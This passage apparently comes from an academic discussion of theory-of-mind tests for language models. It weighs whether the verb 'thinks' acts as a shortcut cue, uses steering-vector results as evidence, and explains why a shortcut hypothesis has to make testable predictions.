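Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest a middle position, in which the word "thinks" and the familiar plot may help or hinder genuine social reasoning, but their influence does not show that such reasoning is absent. On this view, a wrong answer shows that the cue outweighed what the model had inferred about David, if anything.

This interpretation is reasonable for a model whose log-odds still change with what David saw. It would be much less plausible for a model that ignored what he saw under every wording, since the verb would have no such sensitivity to interfere with.

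Kouwenhoven and colleagues set a high standard for attributing theory of mind. They want a model to do equally well whether or not the character saw the object being moved. People don't quite meet that standard, so a model can fall short of it without lacking theory of mind.

### What a shortcut hypothesis has to predict

A sceptic can always suggest that a model passed by using some uncontrolled cue. No finite test could refute this, because every story contains more words and regularities than researchers can balance. To be testable, a shortcut hypothesis must specify the cue and the answer it favours. It must also predict how the model will respond when a researcher varies either the cue or the character's information while holding the other fixed.

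The verb rule meets these conditions. In its simplest form, the rule is that the word "thinks" makes a model more likely to answer with the start location, whatever the character saw.

| Prediction | What would count against it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Thinks" helps when the character missed the move and hurts when he saw it | The verb helps, or hurts, in both kinds of story | As predicted, across the 17 models |
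| Subtracting the "think" vector lowers false-belief scores and raises true-belief scores | No change, or both scores move the same way | As predicted |
| Adding the vector does the opposite | The same | Mixed |
| Replacing "thinks" with "knows" in a true-belief story removes the push | The model still names the start location as often | Not covered by the two endings tested |

These results aren't equally strong evidence. Kouwenhoven and colleagues used the verb to explain the crossover after seeing it, whereas the steering experiment could have contradicted the explanation. Adding the vector gave mixed results, which counts against the simple rule unless a redundant addition merely disrupts the model, and that possibility needs its own test.

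A cue proposed only after the results are in can fit them by chance. Suppose a model gets six of twelve stories right, and a researcher looks for a yes-or-no feature that separates those six from the rest. A random feature would separate them perfectly, whichever group had it, about once in 2,048 tries. With a thousand unrelated features, the chance of finding at least one that does is about 39%. A feature has to predict the model's answers to new stories before it counts as an explanation.

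Some explanations are too general to predict anything. *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant* (Cummins, Elson and Hussey, 2025) points out that the text in a model's context can account for any effect in its output. The paper treats this as a fact about how models work, not as a rival hypothesis. "The model is only predicting the next word" is also too general, because it is true of a base model whether or not the model tracks David's belief while computing its prediction.

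Likewise, those who credit models with belief tracking can't attribute every failure to an awkward sentence or an extra inference unless they also say which change to the story should restore the right answer. SCALPEL makes such claims testable by adding one inference at a time. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* similarly recommends that, for tests in general, researchers first define an ability and specify how behaviour should change under controlled manipulations.

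If a model passes after researchers have balanced a cue, relying on that cue does not explain the pass, and the sceptic needs a new hypothesis that makes its own prediction. For the wine story, the rule based on "watches" would be a natural next candidate, because it and belief tracking predict different answers if David is watching television during the move.
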